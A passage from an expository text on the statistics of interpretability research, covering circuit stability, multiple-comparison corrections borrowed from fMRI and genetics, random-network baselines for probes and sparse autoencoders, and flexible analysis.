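With 1,000 prompts from 5 templates, the squared standard error is 0.0082/5 + 0.01/1000, or 0.00164 + 0.00001. The second term is negligible, so adding a million prompts from the same templates would leave the standard error at about 0.04. Spreading the original 1,000 prompts over 50 templates would cut it to about 0.013. For the general claim, the 1,000 prompts give about as much precision as 11 prompts, each from a different template.

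Ignoring the templates can also create false positives. If the head's average effect across all IOI templates were zero and the spread between templates were the same, the first analysis would still give a significant result more than 80% of the time.

Even the second analysis assumes that the five templates resemble a random draw from all the templates of interest, whereas in practice researchers write down the ones that come to mind.

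### How much circuits change with the data

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the choice of prompts affects a circuit. They began with the effect of patching a single connection, or edge, on a single prompt. Calculating this effect exactly takes two runs of the network, so covering all 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompts would take about 65 million runs. They therefore calculated exact scores only for GPT-2 small, on IOI and on Greater-Than, a task in which the model completes a phrase such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

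The standard deviation of an edge's exact score across prompts was often about half the mean score. Most researchers use a faster approximation based on gradients, which measure how quickly the output would change if an activation changed slightly. With this approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

The average can be reliable despite this much variation. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 1,000 independent prompts has a standard error of about 3% of the mean. The larger problem arises when the software ranks the edges and keeps those with the highest scores. If several edges score near the cut-off, a small change in the data can change which of them enter the circuit.

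Méloux and colleagues tested whole circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a newer model from Meta, using the fast method. Their third task was subject-verb agreement, where the model has to choose between forms such as "is" and "are". They compared the circuits by Jaccard overlap, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. They changed the data in three ways:

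| Change to the data | Average Jaccard overlap | Share of edges in common, for two circuits of equal size |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap: redraw the same prompts at random, so that some appear several times and others not at all | 0.561 | 72% |
| New prompts of the same kind | 0.790 | 88% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 89% |

They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. Of their eight reported combinations of model and task, only GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement met that standard, with an identical circuit every time.

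### Why the bootstrap looked worse

Bootstrapping the old prompts changes the circuit more than collecting new ones does. This is odd, because researchers use the bootstrap to estimate how much a result would vary from one dataset to the next. If the datasets are of similar size and kind, the circuits should overlap about as much in both cases.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise, while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts. This does not explain the gap, because a new set of prompts brings sampling noise too. They also left subject-verb agreement out of the paraphrasing test, but that does not explain the gap either, because the gap is even wider on the five combinations of model and task that appear in all three tests. The average overlaps for those five are 0.43 for the bootstrap, 0.75 for new prompts and 0.80 for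 paraphrases.

More likely, the bootstrap started from a different set of prompts. For the two Llama models on IOI, the bootstrap circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 66–69% of prompts. With new or paraphrased prompts, this happened on only 15–22%. Redrawing the same prompts should not raise the error that much. If the original sets did differ, 0.561 and 0.790 do not fairly compare the bootstrap with new data.

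Some of the circuits were also tiny. On IOI, the instruction-tuned Llama model's circuits had between 3 and 12 edges, depending on the settings. If two seven-edge circuits share all but one edge, their Jaccard overlap is 6/8, or 0.75, which is below the proposed standard. Jaccard overlap also counts marginal and crucial edges equally, so Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a low-scoring circuit could still contain a stable core.

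### Noise, wording and a misleading ratio

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that the instability has several causes and that some of it is avoidable. The standard fast method, EAP-IG, moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in small steps, averages the gradient over those steps, and multiplies that average by the total change in the activation. The result can be badly wrong if the activation changes mostly at one stage. Suppose an activation rises by 9 in the first half, where the gradient is 0, and by 1 in the second half, where the gradient is 2. Its real contribution is 0 × 9 + 2 × 1 = 2, but the standard method multiplies the average gradient of 1 by the total change of 10 and gets 10.

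Their replacement, CEAP, multiplies the gradient by the change in the activation at each step and sums the results. They drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and analysed each template separately. Across four models, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as the standard method's, and often more. Both methods' circuits reproduced the full model's behaviour about equally well, so CEAP had not become more stable by choosing irrelevant edges.

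The differences between templates remained under a better scoring method. When Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt in GPT-2 small, the subject-verb agreement templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups.

They also tested a circuit from one prompt on another. For the prompt "The teachers the parent", the full model favoured the right verb form by 12 percentage points, and the prompt's own circuit favoured it by 7. The circuit from "The senators like to watch television shows and" instead favoured the wrong form by 22 points. The reverse swap worked fairly well. On the senators prompt, the circuit from the teachers prompt favoured the right form by 26 points, compared with 35 for the full model. This is only one pair of prompts, but it shows that a circuit that works on one template can favour the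 wrong verb form on another.

This is compatible with the overlap of 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrases, because they averaged scores over a whole dataset before choosing the edges. Two datasets with a similar mixture of templates can give similar averages even if no single prompt uses the resulting circuit.

Wu and colleagues conclude that finding a comprehensive circuit for a task may be impossible because there is no limit to the number of templates, but this goes further than their evidence. In 12 models trained to write code, the average overlap between circuits from different templates ranged from 0.21 to 0.45. Each circuit contained about 5% of the edges, so two random circuits of that size would overlap by less than 0.03. The templates evidently share a good deal. Psychologists also face an unlimited supply of sentences, so they sample many of them and report the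 spread. This works for claims about typical behaviour, but not for a claim that a model is safe whatever the user types, because an attacker can search for the template on which the circuit fails.

Wu and colleagues consider the variation in faithfulness scores for individual prompts largely harmless. These scores divide the circuit's effect by the full model's, so they become extreme when the full model's effect is close to zero. If the full model's effect is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.05, the score is 500%, although the two differ by only 0.04. If the effects are 0.50 and 0.40, the score is 80%, although the difference is larger, at 0.10. Wu and colleagues recommend adding up the effects over all prompts before dividing. The original IOI circuit's 87% faithfulness is calculated in this way, as a ratio of averages.

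### Certified circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, developed a way to guarantee that a circuit has a degree of stability. In their main experiments on image recognition, they took 50 photographs of one class of object, such as crocodiles. They deleted each photograph with a probability of 60%, ran an ordinary circuit-finding method on the rest and repeated this 1,000 times. They kept a component only if the evidence showed that it would enter the circuit in more than 95% of such runs. If a component was neither in nor out that consistently, they labelled it undecided and left it out of the circuit.

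They proved that, with 99.9% confidence, each decision to include or exclude a component would stay the same if someone added, removed or replaced up to a certain number of examples. That number was one for the photographs. It was as high as 59 for some language tasks, but this required deleting 99% of the examples in each run, leaving an average of one of the 100 prompts per task.

When Anani and colleagues repeated the image procedure 40 times, the circuits had an average overlap of 0.973. This figure is not comparable with the 0.561 for the bootstrap, because they used the same photographs and trained network every time and changed only which photographs they randomly deleted. They describe the procedure as "stable by construction". In a harder test, they looked for the circuits again in different collections of images, and the certified circuits generally still overlapped more than ordinary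 ones.

A stable circuit can still be wrong. A method that always returned the same ten heads would have a perfect overlap of 1, whether or not those heads mattered for the task. If every photograph of a crocodile also showed water, a component that detects water could easily be certified as part of the crocodile circuit. Anani and colleagues caution that their guarantees hold only relative to the chosen dataset, but their theorem does not establish their further claim that the circuits "provably reflect the concept rather than dataset-specific artifacts".

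Their accuracy results do not settle the matter either. On especially difficult photographs, the full network recognised 7% and the certified circuits recognised 94%. A circuit that succeeds where the network fails describes the network's behaviour poorly. They also tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles.

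Méloux and colleagues report a similar case for subject-verb agreement in the basic Llama model. With new prompts, the circuits had an average overlap of 0.80 but gave a different answer from the full model on 77% of prompts. High overlap therefore rules out only one source of error, though low overlap is still a good reason to doubt a circuit. Several circuits may also explain the same behaviour equally well, and a stable method could keep finding the same one.

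### From one network to another

All these tests of stability stay within one trained network at a time. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what researchers may infer about networks they have not studied. The first difficulty is to say when two networks have the same circuit. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect head 9 of layer 9 to do the same job in two networks. Trott proposes five ways in which components might correspond:

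- Function: they do the same job.
- Development: they appear at a similar point in training.
- Position: they are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth.
- Relation: they interact with other components in the same way.
- Configuration: they have a similar geometry, for example in the network's weights.

Trott tested two of these, development and position, on heads that attend mainly to the previous token. The test covered four sizes of Pythia, a family of research models trained on the same data, with nine seeds per size. The heads emerged at almost the same time in every network, after about 1,000 training steps. Their growth curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. The heads' positions varied much more. In the smallest model, for example, they tended to appear in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others.

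This was an easy case, as Trott acknowledges. Attending to the previous token is simple and useful for almost any text, and the networks were closely related. The test also measured only where the heads attended, not what they contributed to the output. A circuit for something as specific as deception could vary much more between seeds.

The number of networks limits what researchers can conclude, however many prompts they use on each. If only 5% of seeds produced a certain circuit, a team that trained one network would have a 5% chance of finding it. Finding the circuit in one network therefore cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, that it is that rare. If all nine of nine seeds had the circuit, the team could conclude with the same confidence that at least 72% of seeds would have it. Developers seldom release several seeds of a large model, and the models they do release are not a random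 sample of those they could have trained.

Other seeds matter less for a safety claim about one deployed model, because that model is the whole population of interest. Its developer still needs to test many templates and repeat the work when further training changes the network.

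## Many tests at once, and what to compare a finding against

Searching every component of a network involves thousands of tests, and each test is another chance of a false positive. Brain imaging researchers have the same problem when they test many voxels, and the best-known example is a scan of a dead fish.

### A salmon in the scanner

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, scanned a dead salmon with fMRI. They showed it photographs of people in social situations, in ten-second blocks separated by 12 seconds of rest, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. The scanner recorded 140 images in under six minutes, and the team analysed the data much as they would have for a living volunteer.

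They compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest, using a threshold of p < 0.001 and ignoring any group of fewer than three adjacent voxels. Of the 8,064 voxels searched, 16 passed. Several of these formed a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres inside the brain cavity, and their full article under the same title describes a smaller cluster in the spinal column. They then corrected for the number of tests by two standard methods, and no voxel passed under either, even when they relaxed the corrected threshold from 0.05 to 0.25.

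The uncorrected threshold of 0.001 at each voxel was common in early fMRI studies, according to *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, and is 50 times stricter than 0.05. But across 8,064 voxels, it would still give about 8 significant voxels by chance, even in a brain that is doing nothing. Across the roughly 60,000 voxels of a human brain, it would give about 60.

False positives also tend to form clusters, because researchers usually blur the images, which spreads a chance fluctuation in one voxel to its neighbours. A cluster looks more like a brain region than scattered voxels do, and requiring a minimum size of three voxels does little to exclude it.

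Many fMRI researchers did not correct for running many tests at once. Bennett and colleagues found that 74% of the fMRI studies they checked in the 2008 volumes of *NeuroImage* had used a correction, but only 9 of 42 researchers at one conference poster session had. Every major software package offered suitable corrections, so the team suspected that researchers did not want to risk their results.

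### Family-wise error and false discovery

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a whole set of tests. If all the null hypotheses are true, and researchers run m independent tests at threshold α, it is

1 − (1 − α)^m

If there is no real effect, the chance of at least one false positive at α = 0.05 is 5% for one test, 40% for 10 independent tests and 99.4% for 100. For 8,064 independent tests at α = 0.001, it is 99.97%. Neighbouring voxels are not independent, so the chance for the salmon scan was lower, but a false positive was still very likely.

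The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold, α, by the number of tests, m. The probability that at least one of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their probabilities, so the chance of any false positive across the m tests is at most m × α/m = α. This holds whether or not the tests are independent. For the salmon, the corrected threshold would be 0.05/8,064, or about 0.000006. When signals in neighbouring voxels rise and fall together, there are in effect fewer separate tests, and Bonferroni is stricter than it needs to be. The salmon team therefore used a method that accounts for the smoothness of the images.

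The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the significant results. Controlling it limits that share instead of trying to prevent every false positive. Researchers usually do this with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. To keep the rate at or below 5% across m tests, they sort the p-values from smallest to largest and give the one at rank k a cut-off of k × 0.05/m. They then find the largest p-value that is at or below its own cut-off, and count it and all smaller ones as significant.

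Suppose a team tests ten heads, and five of them have the p-values below. The other five are all above 0.2.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni cut-off | Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.005 | 0.025 |

Without correction, all five heads are significant at 0.05. Two pass Bonferroni and four pass Benjamini-Hochberg.

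When there are no real effects, every finding is false, so the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate. A false discovery rate of 5% then means a 5% chance of finding anything, which is why neither method found activity in the salmon. When some effects are real, controlling the false discovery rate gives more power than controlling the family-wise rate. It suits a list of candidates for further tests, but family-wise control is better for a conclusion that depends on one particular finding being right.

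### From a million variants to 32,491 edges

Geneticists derived their genome-wide threshold from the Bonferroni correction. The genome has many millions of variants, but people tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so testing all the common ones amounts to about a million independent tests:

0.05 / 1,000,000 = 0.00000005, or 5 × 10⁻⁸

Candidate-gene researchers usually kept the 0.05 threshold, although collectively they were testing many genes. If they had tested 200 genes unrelated to depression once each, they would have found about ten significant links by chance, on average.

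To keep 80% power, a study needs about five times as many people at the strict threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸ as at 0.05. For the depression variant with an odds ratio of 1.044, that means about 172,000 people instead of 34,100. But a positive result at the strict threshold is far more convincing. At 80% power, it multiplies the odds that a variant matters by 16 million, compared with 16 at 0.05.

In GPT-2 small, researchers can test 32,491 edges. If none of them mattered for a task, testing each at a p-value threshold of 0.05 would still select about 1,625 by chance. That is 5% of the network, the same share as the circuits that Wu and colleagues found in code-writing models. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/32,491, or about 0.0000015, so an effect must be about 4.8 standard errors from zero to pass.

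Circuit researchers often skip p-values and keep the edges with the highest scores, but ranking does not avoid the problem of many tests. Among 32,491 scores of pure noise, the highest would typically lie about four standard errors above zero, and that score would look impressive by itself. Zhang and Nanda's rule, which counts a head as detected if its effect is at least two standard deviations from the average head's, has a similar weakness. If the effects followed a bell curve, about 7 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads would pass whether or not any head had a special role.

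A stricter threshold makes false negatives more likely, which is a problem when the claim is that a network has no component of a certain kind. Suppose an edge contributes to a dangerous behaviour, with a true effect of three standard errors. A single test at 0.05 would detect it 85% of the time, but a test with a Bonferroni correction for 32,491 edges would detect it only about 4% of the time. A developer who reported "no significant edges" after such a correction would therefore have given very little evidence that no such edge exists.

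### When the correction itself is wrong

A corrected p-value is only as reliable as its assumptions about noise. Brain imaging researchers learned this from cluster inference, the most common way of correcting fMRI results. Researchers first keep all voxels that pass a lenient threshold, such as p < 0.01. They then calculate whether any clump of surviving voxels is larger than noise would produce, which requires a model of how smooth the noise is.

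In *Cluster failure*, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016) tested that model on real brain scans of people at rest, which they analysed as if the people had been doing a task. Any "task effect" was therefore a false positive, and a sound method with a family-wise error rate of 5% should have produced false positives in 5% of analyses. Across 3 million group analyses in three popular software packages, tests of individual voxels had error rates below 5%, but cluster inference had error rates far above 5%.

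The family-wise error rate depended on the threshold in the first step. At p < 0.01, it was 50% or more, according to Nichols's NISOx blog post *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016). At p < 0.001, it was much closer to 5%, though almost always above it. The rates were likely too high because noise in distant voxels is more strongly correlated than the model assumed, and because the noise is smoother in some parts of the brain than in others.

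A permutation test did much better. Researchers randomly reassign people to groups, repeat the analysis and record the largest cluster, many times over. The recorded sizes show what chance produces in these data, so the test doesn't need a formula for smoothness. Error rates were accurate except in some tests of a single group, where the noise in the data was probably skewed.

The paper caused alarm because it implied that some 40,000 fMRI studies were in doubt. That was an estimate of the whole fMRI literature, and Nichols soon regretted it. The authors submitted a correction, which the journal first declined and then published, so that the paper now questions "the validity of a number of fMRI studies". On the blog, Nichols made a rough estimate of the real number:

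40,000 papers × 0.80 with original data × 0.59 with a correction × 0.79 with cluster inference × 0.24 with a first threshold of 0.01 or looser ≈ 3,600

Even those papers may be right, because a strong effect would survive a better analysis. The same calculation suggests that about 13,000 papers made no correction at all. It relies on a survey, described in *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies*, in which 41% of 241 studies from 2007 to 2012 reported no formal correction. Failing to correct was therefore probably a bigger problem than the faulty correction that made the news.

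Slotnick objected that a resting brain is still active, so resting scans are not truly null. Nichols, Eklund and Knutsson (2017), in *A defense of using resting state fMRI as null data*, replied that the same spontaneous activity is present during tasks, where it acts as noise. They had also randomly split people who all did the same task into two groups and compared the groups. The false positive rates were the same as with resting scans. This is a convincing answer, because random groups differ only by chance, whatever the people's brains are doing.

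Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017), in a commentary also titled *Cluster failure*, pointed out that the results depend heavily on the resolution to which researchers resample the images, which the 2016 paper had not discussed. The exact error rates may not apply to every study. But this does little to support cluster inference, because its reliability would then depend on a processing setting that has nothing to do with the brain.

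Resting scans made a good null because they had all the complicated noise of real data and lacked only the claimed effect. A null model for a neural network should likewise differ from the real network only in lacking the claimed effect.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Interpretability researchers can build such a null by replacing a network's learned weights with random numbers while keeping the architecture and inputs the same. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues did this with image classifiers to test saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly influenced the network's decision. Some maps still looked plausible after the weights were randomised, as Méloux and colleagues (2025) recount in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. A viewer who sees a bird's outline highlighted may think the network has recognised a bird, when the map mostly traces the edges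 in the picture.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made several random versions of each. In one, they replaced every weight matrix with noise of the same mean and variance. In another, they kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each input token) and randomised the rest. They also used Pythia's published weights from before training.

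They trained sparse autoencoders on each version and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. For each feature, a language model read texts that activated it and wrote an explanation. The language model then used the explanation to judge whether marked words in other texts were the ones that activated the feature. A good score means the explanation predicts the feature's behaviour.

In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed the trained network fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word had a different input each time it appeared. Scores then fell almost to chance, which shows that the overlap did not come from a scoring method that rates everything highly.

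The explanations for the random networks may well be accurate. Random weights still turn each word into its own pattern of activations, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds only to "Tuesday", and "responds to Tuesday" is a correct explanation of it. But such a feature doesn't show that the network has learned a concept of Tuesday. To support that claim, a trained network's explanations have to score better than a random network's.

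Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how widely each feature's activity spread across different tokens. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. In the random networks, features tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth. The explanation scores also separated trained from random networks better in the smaller models. They therefore claim only that a high average score is not enough to show that a sparse autoencoder has learned something from a trained network, not that it learns nothing.

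Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which gives each feature a direction in the space of activations. They froze one or the other at its random starting values. In a less strict version, they let each decoder direction move during training, up to a limited angle from its random start.

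The paper's main claim is that these baselines match fully trained autoencoders. On one design, the baselines scored 0.87 against the trained autoencoders' 0.90 for explanations, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts with a probe, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts in the model.

The softer version is responsible for much of this. It is not very random, because its directions can turn by up to 37 degrees, which lets it learn a great deal. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Two random directions in the studied model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, but a direction that turns 37 degrees towards a useful feature can reach a similarity of 0.6 with that feature.

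The fully frozen versions are a fairer null, and trained autoencoders beat them on only some measures. In one comparison, a frozen decoder detected concepts as accurately as the trained autoencoder (0.70 for both). On editing facts, the frozen versions scored roughly 0.6 and the trained one scored 0.72 to 0.74. In another design, the frozen versions accounted for about 60% of the variation in the activations, compared with 85% for the trained one. So success at detecting concepts is weak evidence that an autoencoder has learned anything, but the other two measures do reflect some learning.

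Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data in which they had planted 3,200 features. When some features were common and others rare, three of four standard autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of them, and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. The autoencoders still accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, so a good reconstruction did not mean that most features had been found. An autoencoder could likewise reconstruct most of a network's activations but have no entry for a deception feature that the network rarely uses, so a missing entry doesn't show that the network lacks the feature.

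### Three probes against a hundred random networks

To turn such comparisons into a formal test, Méloux and colleagues propose running the same analysis on the real network and on B random ones. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of null results at least as large as the real one) / (B + 1)

If training made no difference, the real network would be another random draw, so its result would be equally likely to rank anywhere among all B + 1 results. The 1 in the numerator counts the real result, so p can never be zero. If 3 of 100 random networks do at least as well as the real one, p = (3 + 1)/(100 + 1) = 4/101, or about 0.04.

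They tried this on three probing tasks, each with 100 random networks:

- **Sentiment.** They trained probes on BERT, a language model from 2018, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer beat random guessing by a wide margin. None was significantly better than probes on randomised copies of BERT, though the later layers showed a clear upward trend.
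- **Parts of speech.** Probes had to identify nouns, verbs and so on in 500 sentences. Only BERT's middle layers were significantly better than the random networks, and the advantage was much smaller than the one over always guessing the most common label.
- **Geography.** Probes on Pythia-160m had to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Here the null kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and after passing through random layers this fell to about 38%. The trained layers slightly improved on the embeddings, and by the end they exceeded the random baseline by about 25 of its standard deviations.

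Random networks do well because much of the answer is already in the words. "Wonderful" and "terrible" produce different activations even with random weights, and a probe trained on labelled reviews can learn which is which. If we compare the probe only with guessing, we credit the network for information that was already in its input. The geography result is the most informative of the three because it separates what the layers add from what the embeddings already contain. The layers added something, but far less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

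The sentiment result does not prove that BERT's training was useless for sentiment. The probes received only an average over each sentence, and a non-significant difference may still be real.

There is also a difficulty with the number of random networks. Méloux and colleagues note that 20 are enough for significance, since the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21, or 0.048. That is true for a single test, but BERT has 12 layers. A Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.05/12, or about 0.0042, and no result with 20 random networks can reach it. The smallest possible p-value has to satisfy

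1/(B + 1) ≤ 0.05/12, so B + 1 ≥ 240 and B ≥ 239

Their 100 random networks are also too few, since the smallest p-value they can give is 1/101, or about 0.0099. With these p-values, no individual layer in the parts-of-speech test could be significant after a Bonferroni correction. A team would need 2,879 random networks to test all 144 heads of GPT-2 small this way, and almost 650,000 to test its 32,491 edges.

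Researchers can avoid much of this problem by borrowing a permutation method from brain imaging. They put the layers on a common scale and record only the best result across all layers for each of 20 random networks. They then compare each layer of the real network with those 20 results. This controls the family-wise error rate, and a layer that beats all 20 has a corrected p-value of 0.048. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure also helps. With 100 random networks, three layers that each reach the minimum p-value of 0.0099 would all pass, because the cut-off at rank three is 3 × 0.05/12 = 0.0125.

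The choice of null matters more than the number of draws, because different nulls test different claims:

| Null | What it keeps | Claim that a better result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The network and its inputs | The activations carry information about the label |
| Fully random weights | The architecture and inputs | Training put the information there or made it easier to read |
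| Random layers, trained embeddings | The architecture, inputs and embeddings | The trained layers add to what the embeddings contain |
| Partly trained network | Everything learned up to that point | Later training added something |
| Random circuits of the same size | The trained network | This circuit matters more than an arbitrary one |

A random network is a weak baseline for some of these claims. Almost any circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) would outperform a random network, because a random network cannot do the task. To show that a particular set of heads is special, researchers need to compare it with other sets in the same network.

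### Putting published circuits to the test

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, made comparisons of this kind for six circuits. Two were synthetic circuits that a program called Tracr had compiled from known instructions, so the right answer was certain. Researchers had found the other four in trained networks. GPT-2 small contains two of these, the IOI circuit and the Greater-Than circuit, which completes a range of years. The other two are in very small networks. One is an induction circuit, which continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, and the other fills in variable names in the documentation of Python code.

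An ideal circuit, they reasoned, should pass three tests:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit should do the task as well as the full model. On a random prompt, each should have about an even chance of outscoring the other, and Shi and colleagues allowed anything between 40% and 60%.
- **Independence.** With the circuit removed, the rest of the network should know nothing about the task. Its scores should therefore have no statistical relation to the full model's scores.
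- **Minimality.** The circuit should have no superfluous edges. To see what a superfluous edge looks like, they added random paths to the circuit and measured how much the score changed when they removed an edge from one. An edge in the original circuit fails if removing it matters no more than that, after a Bonferroni correction for the number of edges.

| Circuit | Equivalence (how often it beats the full model) | Independence | Minimality |
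|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic circuits | Pass (identical performance) | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail (3%) | Pass | Pass |
| IOI | Fail (24%) | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail (7%) | Fail | Fail |
| Python documentation | Fail (10%) | Fail | Unclear |

The last entry is unclear because the main results list the circuit as minimal, while the appendix puts it among those with superfluous edges.

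None of the four discovered circuits passed all three tests, but they were far better than random. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits reproduced the model's behaviour significantly better than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, though a random circuit of that size will often be missing something essential. Both circuits failed the minimality test, and Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the IOI circuit and about half from the Greater-Than circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

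A circuit can fail the equivalence test and still have a high faithfulness score. If it does slightly worse than the model on nearly every prompt, it will lose most of the comparisons, even if its average score is close. Wang and colleagues' figure of 87% for the IOI circuit shows how far the circuit falls short of the model, while the 24% is how often it does better than the model.

A pass on the equivalence or independence test should be interpreted more cautiously than a failure. The null hypothesis in both tests is that the circuit is ideal, so a circuit passes when the data don't reveal a flaw, which is more likely with a small dataset. The induction circuit passed the independence test on only 40 text sequences, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often these tests miss a real flaw.

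The independence test has the opposite weakness. It has no tolerance for small departures from independence, so with enough data even a trace of dependence will make a circuit fail. The Greater-Than circuit failed with a p-value of 0.000 to three decimal places, yet the measured dependence was also 0.000. The induction circuit passed with a dependence of 0.001. The two dependence figures are not strictly comparable, because they come from different tasks and scores, but the p-values do not rank the circuits by how much information remains outside them.

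### When almost everything is significant

Few components of a network have an effect of exactly zero. Because all the heads write to the same residual stream, changing any one of them usually shifts the final scores a little, and researchers can detect these shifts with enough prompts.

Suppose the effect of patching a head varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 0.10, where 1 means a complete return to the right answer. After a Bonferroni correction for the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, an effect has to be about 3.6 standard errors from zero. With 1,000 independent prompts, that means an effect of at least 0.011. With the four million prompts that a single template can provide, 0.0002 is enough, though it would take 5,000 heads with effects of that size to restore the answer. Such a head is a true positive in the sense that its effect is not zero, but an effect that small is hardly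 worth reporting.

It is more useful to ask how large the effect is compared with the effects under a suitable null:

(observed effect − average null effect) / standard deviation of the null effects

Suppose researchers replace heads' outputs with random vectors of the same length as a real patch, and the effects average 0.015 with a standard deviation of 0.01. A head with an effect of 0.02 is half a standard deviation above that average, however small its p-value, while a head with an effect of 0.20 is 18.5 standard deviations above it. Testing more prompts would make the estimates of both heads' effects more precise, but it wouldn't make the weaker head look more important.

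The result still depends on the null distribution. The effects of the other heads in the network might average 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.04. Compared with them, the same strong head stands out by 4.75 standard deviations, down from 18.5 when the comparison was with random vectors. The comparison with random vectors shows that the content of the patch matters, and the comparison with other heads shows that this head matters more than most. A team that reports only that an effect is "significant", without saying what it was compared with, has not established either claim.

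Geneticists face the same situation now that their samples include hundreds of thousands of people. Depression depends on a great many genes with tiny effects, so a large enough study would probably find a significant association for some of the 18 candidate genes too. That would not confirm the original hypothesis that these genes mattered more than others.

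## Flexible analysis

Corrections for multiple tests work only if researchers know how many tests to correct for. They often don't, because the same data allow many reasonable analyses and the published paper describes only one.

### Tests that nobody ran

Flexible analysis means having many defensible ways to analyse the same data and reporting only some of the results. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether carriers of a gene variant respond more strongly to frightening pictures. She plots the data, sees that the difference is clearest among the men, and tests only them. She would have tested only the women if the difference had been clearest among them, and the whole sample otherwise. With equal numbers of men and women and no real effect, at least one of these three tests will be significant about 11.5% of the time, so her false positive rate is more than twice the 0.05 threshold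 even though she ran only one test.

This is not fraud. She invented no data, and she could defend her choice, since men and women may well differ in their response to fear. She may not even realise she had a choice. A Bonferroni correction would not help, because it would count only the test she ran, not the other two she would have run if the data had looked different.

Carp (2012), in *On the Plurality of (Methodological) Worlds*, points out that having many acceptable methods does harm only when researchers report their results selectively, which they can do without meaning to. A team may adjust its settings until its results agree with earlier studies, or leave out some analyses to fit a journal's length limit.

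The number of possible analyses grows quickly. With three yes-or-no choices, such as whether to exclude outliers, there are 2³ = 8 analyses, and with five there are 32. If no effect exists, the chance that at least one analysis is significant at 0.05 is:

| Yes-or-no choices | Possible analyses | Chance if the analyses were independent | Chance if their results are correlated at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
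| 0 | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 2 | 10% | 8% |
| 3 | 8 | 34% | 16% |
| 5 | 32 | 81% | 26% |

The last column is more realistic, because all the analyses use the same data and their results tend to rise and fall together. It treats each test statistic as the sum of a part that all the analyses share and a part of its own:

statistic = √0.8 × shared noise + √0.2 × own noise

Even with this much overlap, five small decisions raise the false positive rate from 5% to 26%.

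### Genetic models, traits and subgroups

Geneticists have to choose a model of how a variant affects a trait. Everyone has two copies of most genes, so a variant with the forms A and a divides people into three groups, AA, Aa and aa. In an additive model, each copy of A adds the same amount to the trait. In a dominant model, one copy of A has the full effect, and in a recessive model, A has an effect only in people with two copies.

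Grabitz, Button and colleagues (2018), in *Logical and Methodological Issues Affecting Genetic Studies of Humans*, simulated a variant that had no effect and tested it under all three models. At least one model gave a significant result in about 10% of runs, compared with the 14% expected from three independent tests. Halving the significance threshold was enough to bring the rate back to 5%, whereas a Bonferroni correction would have divided the threshold by three.

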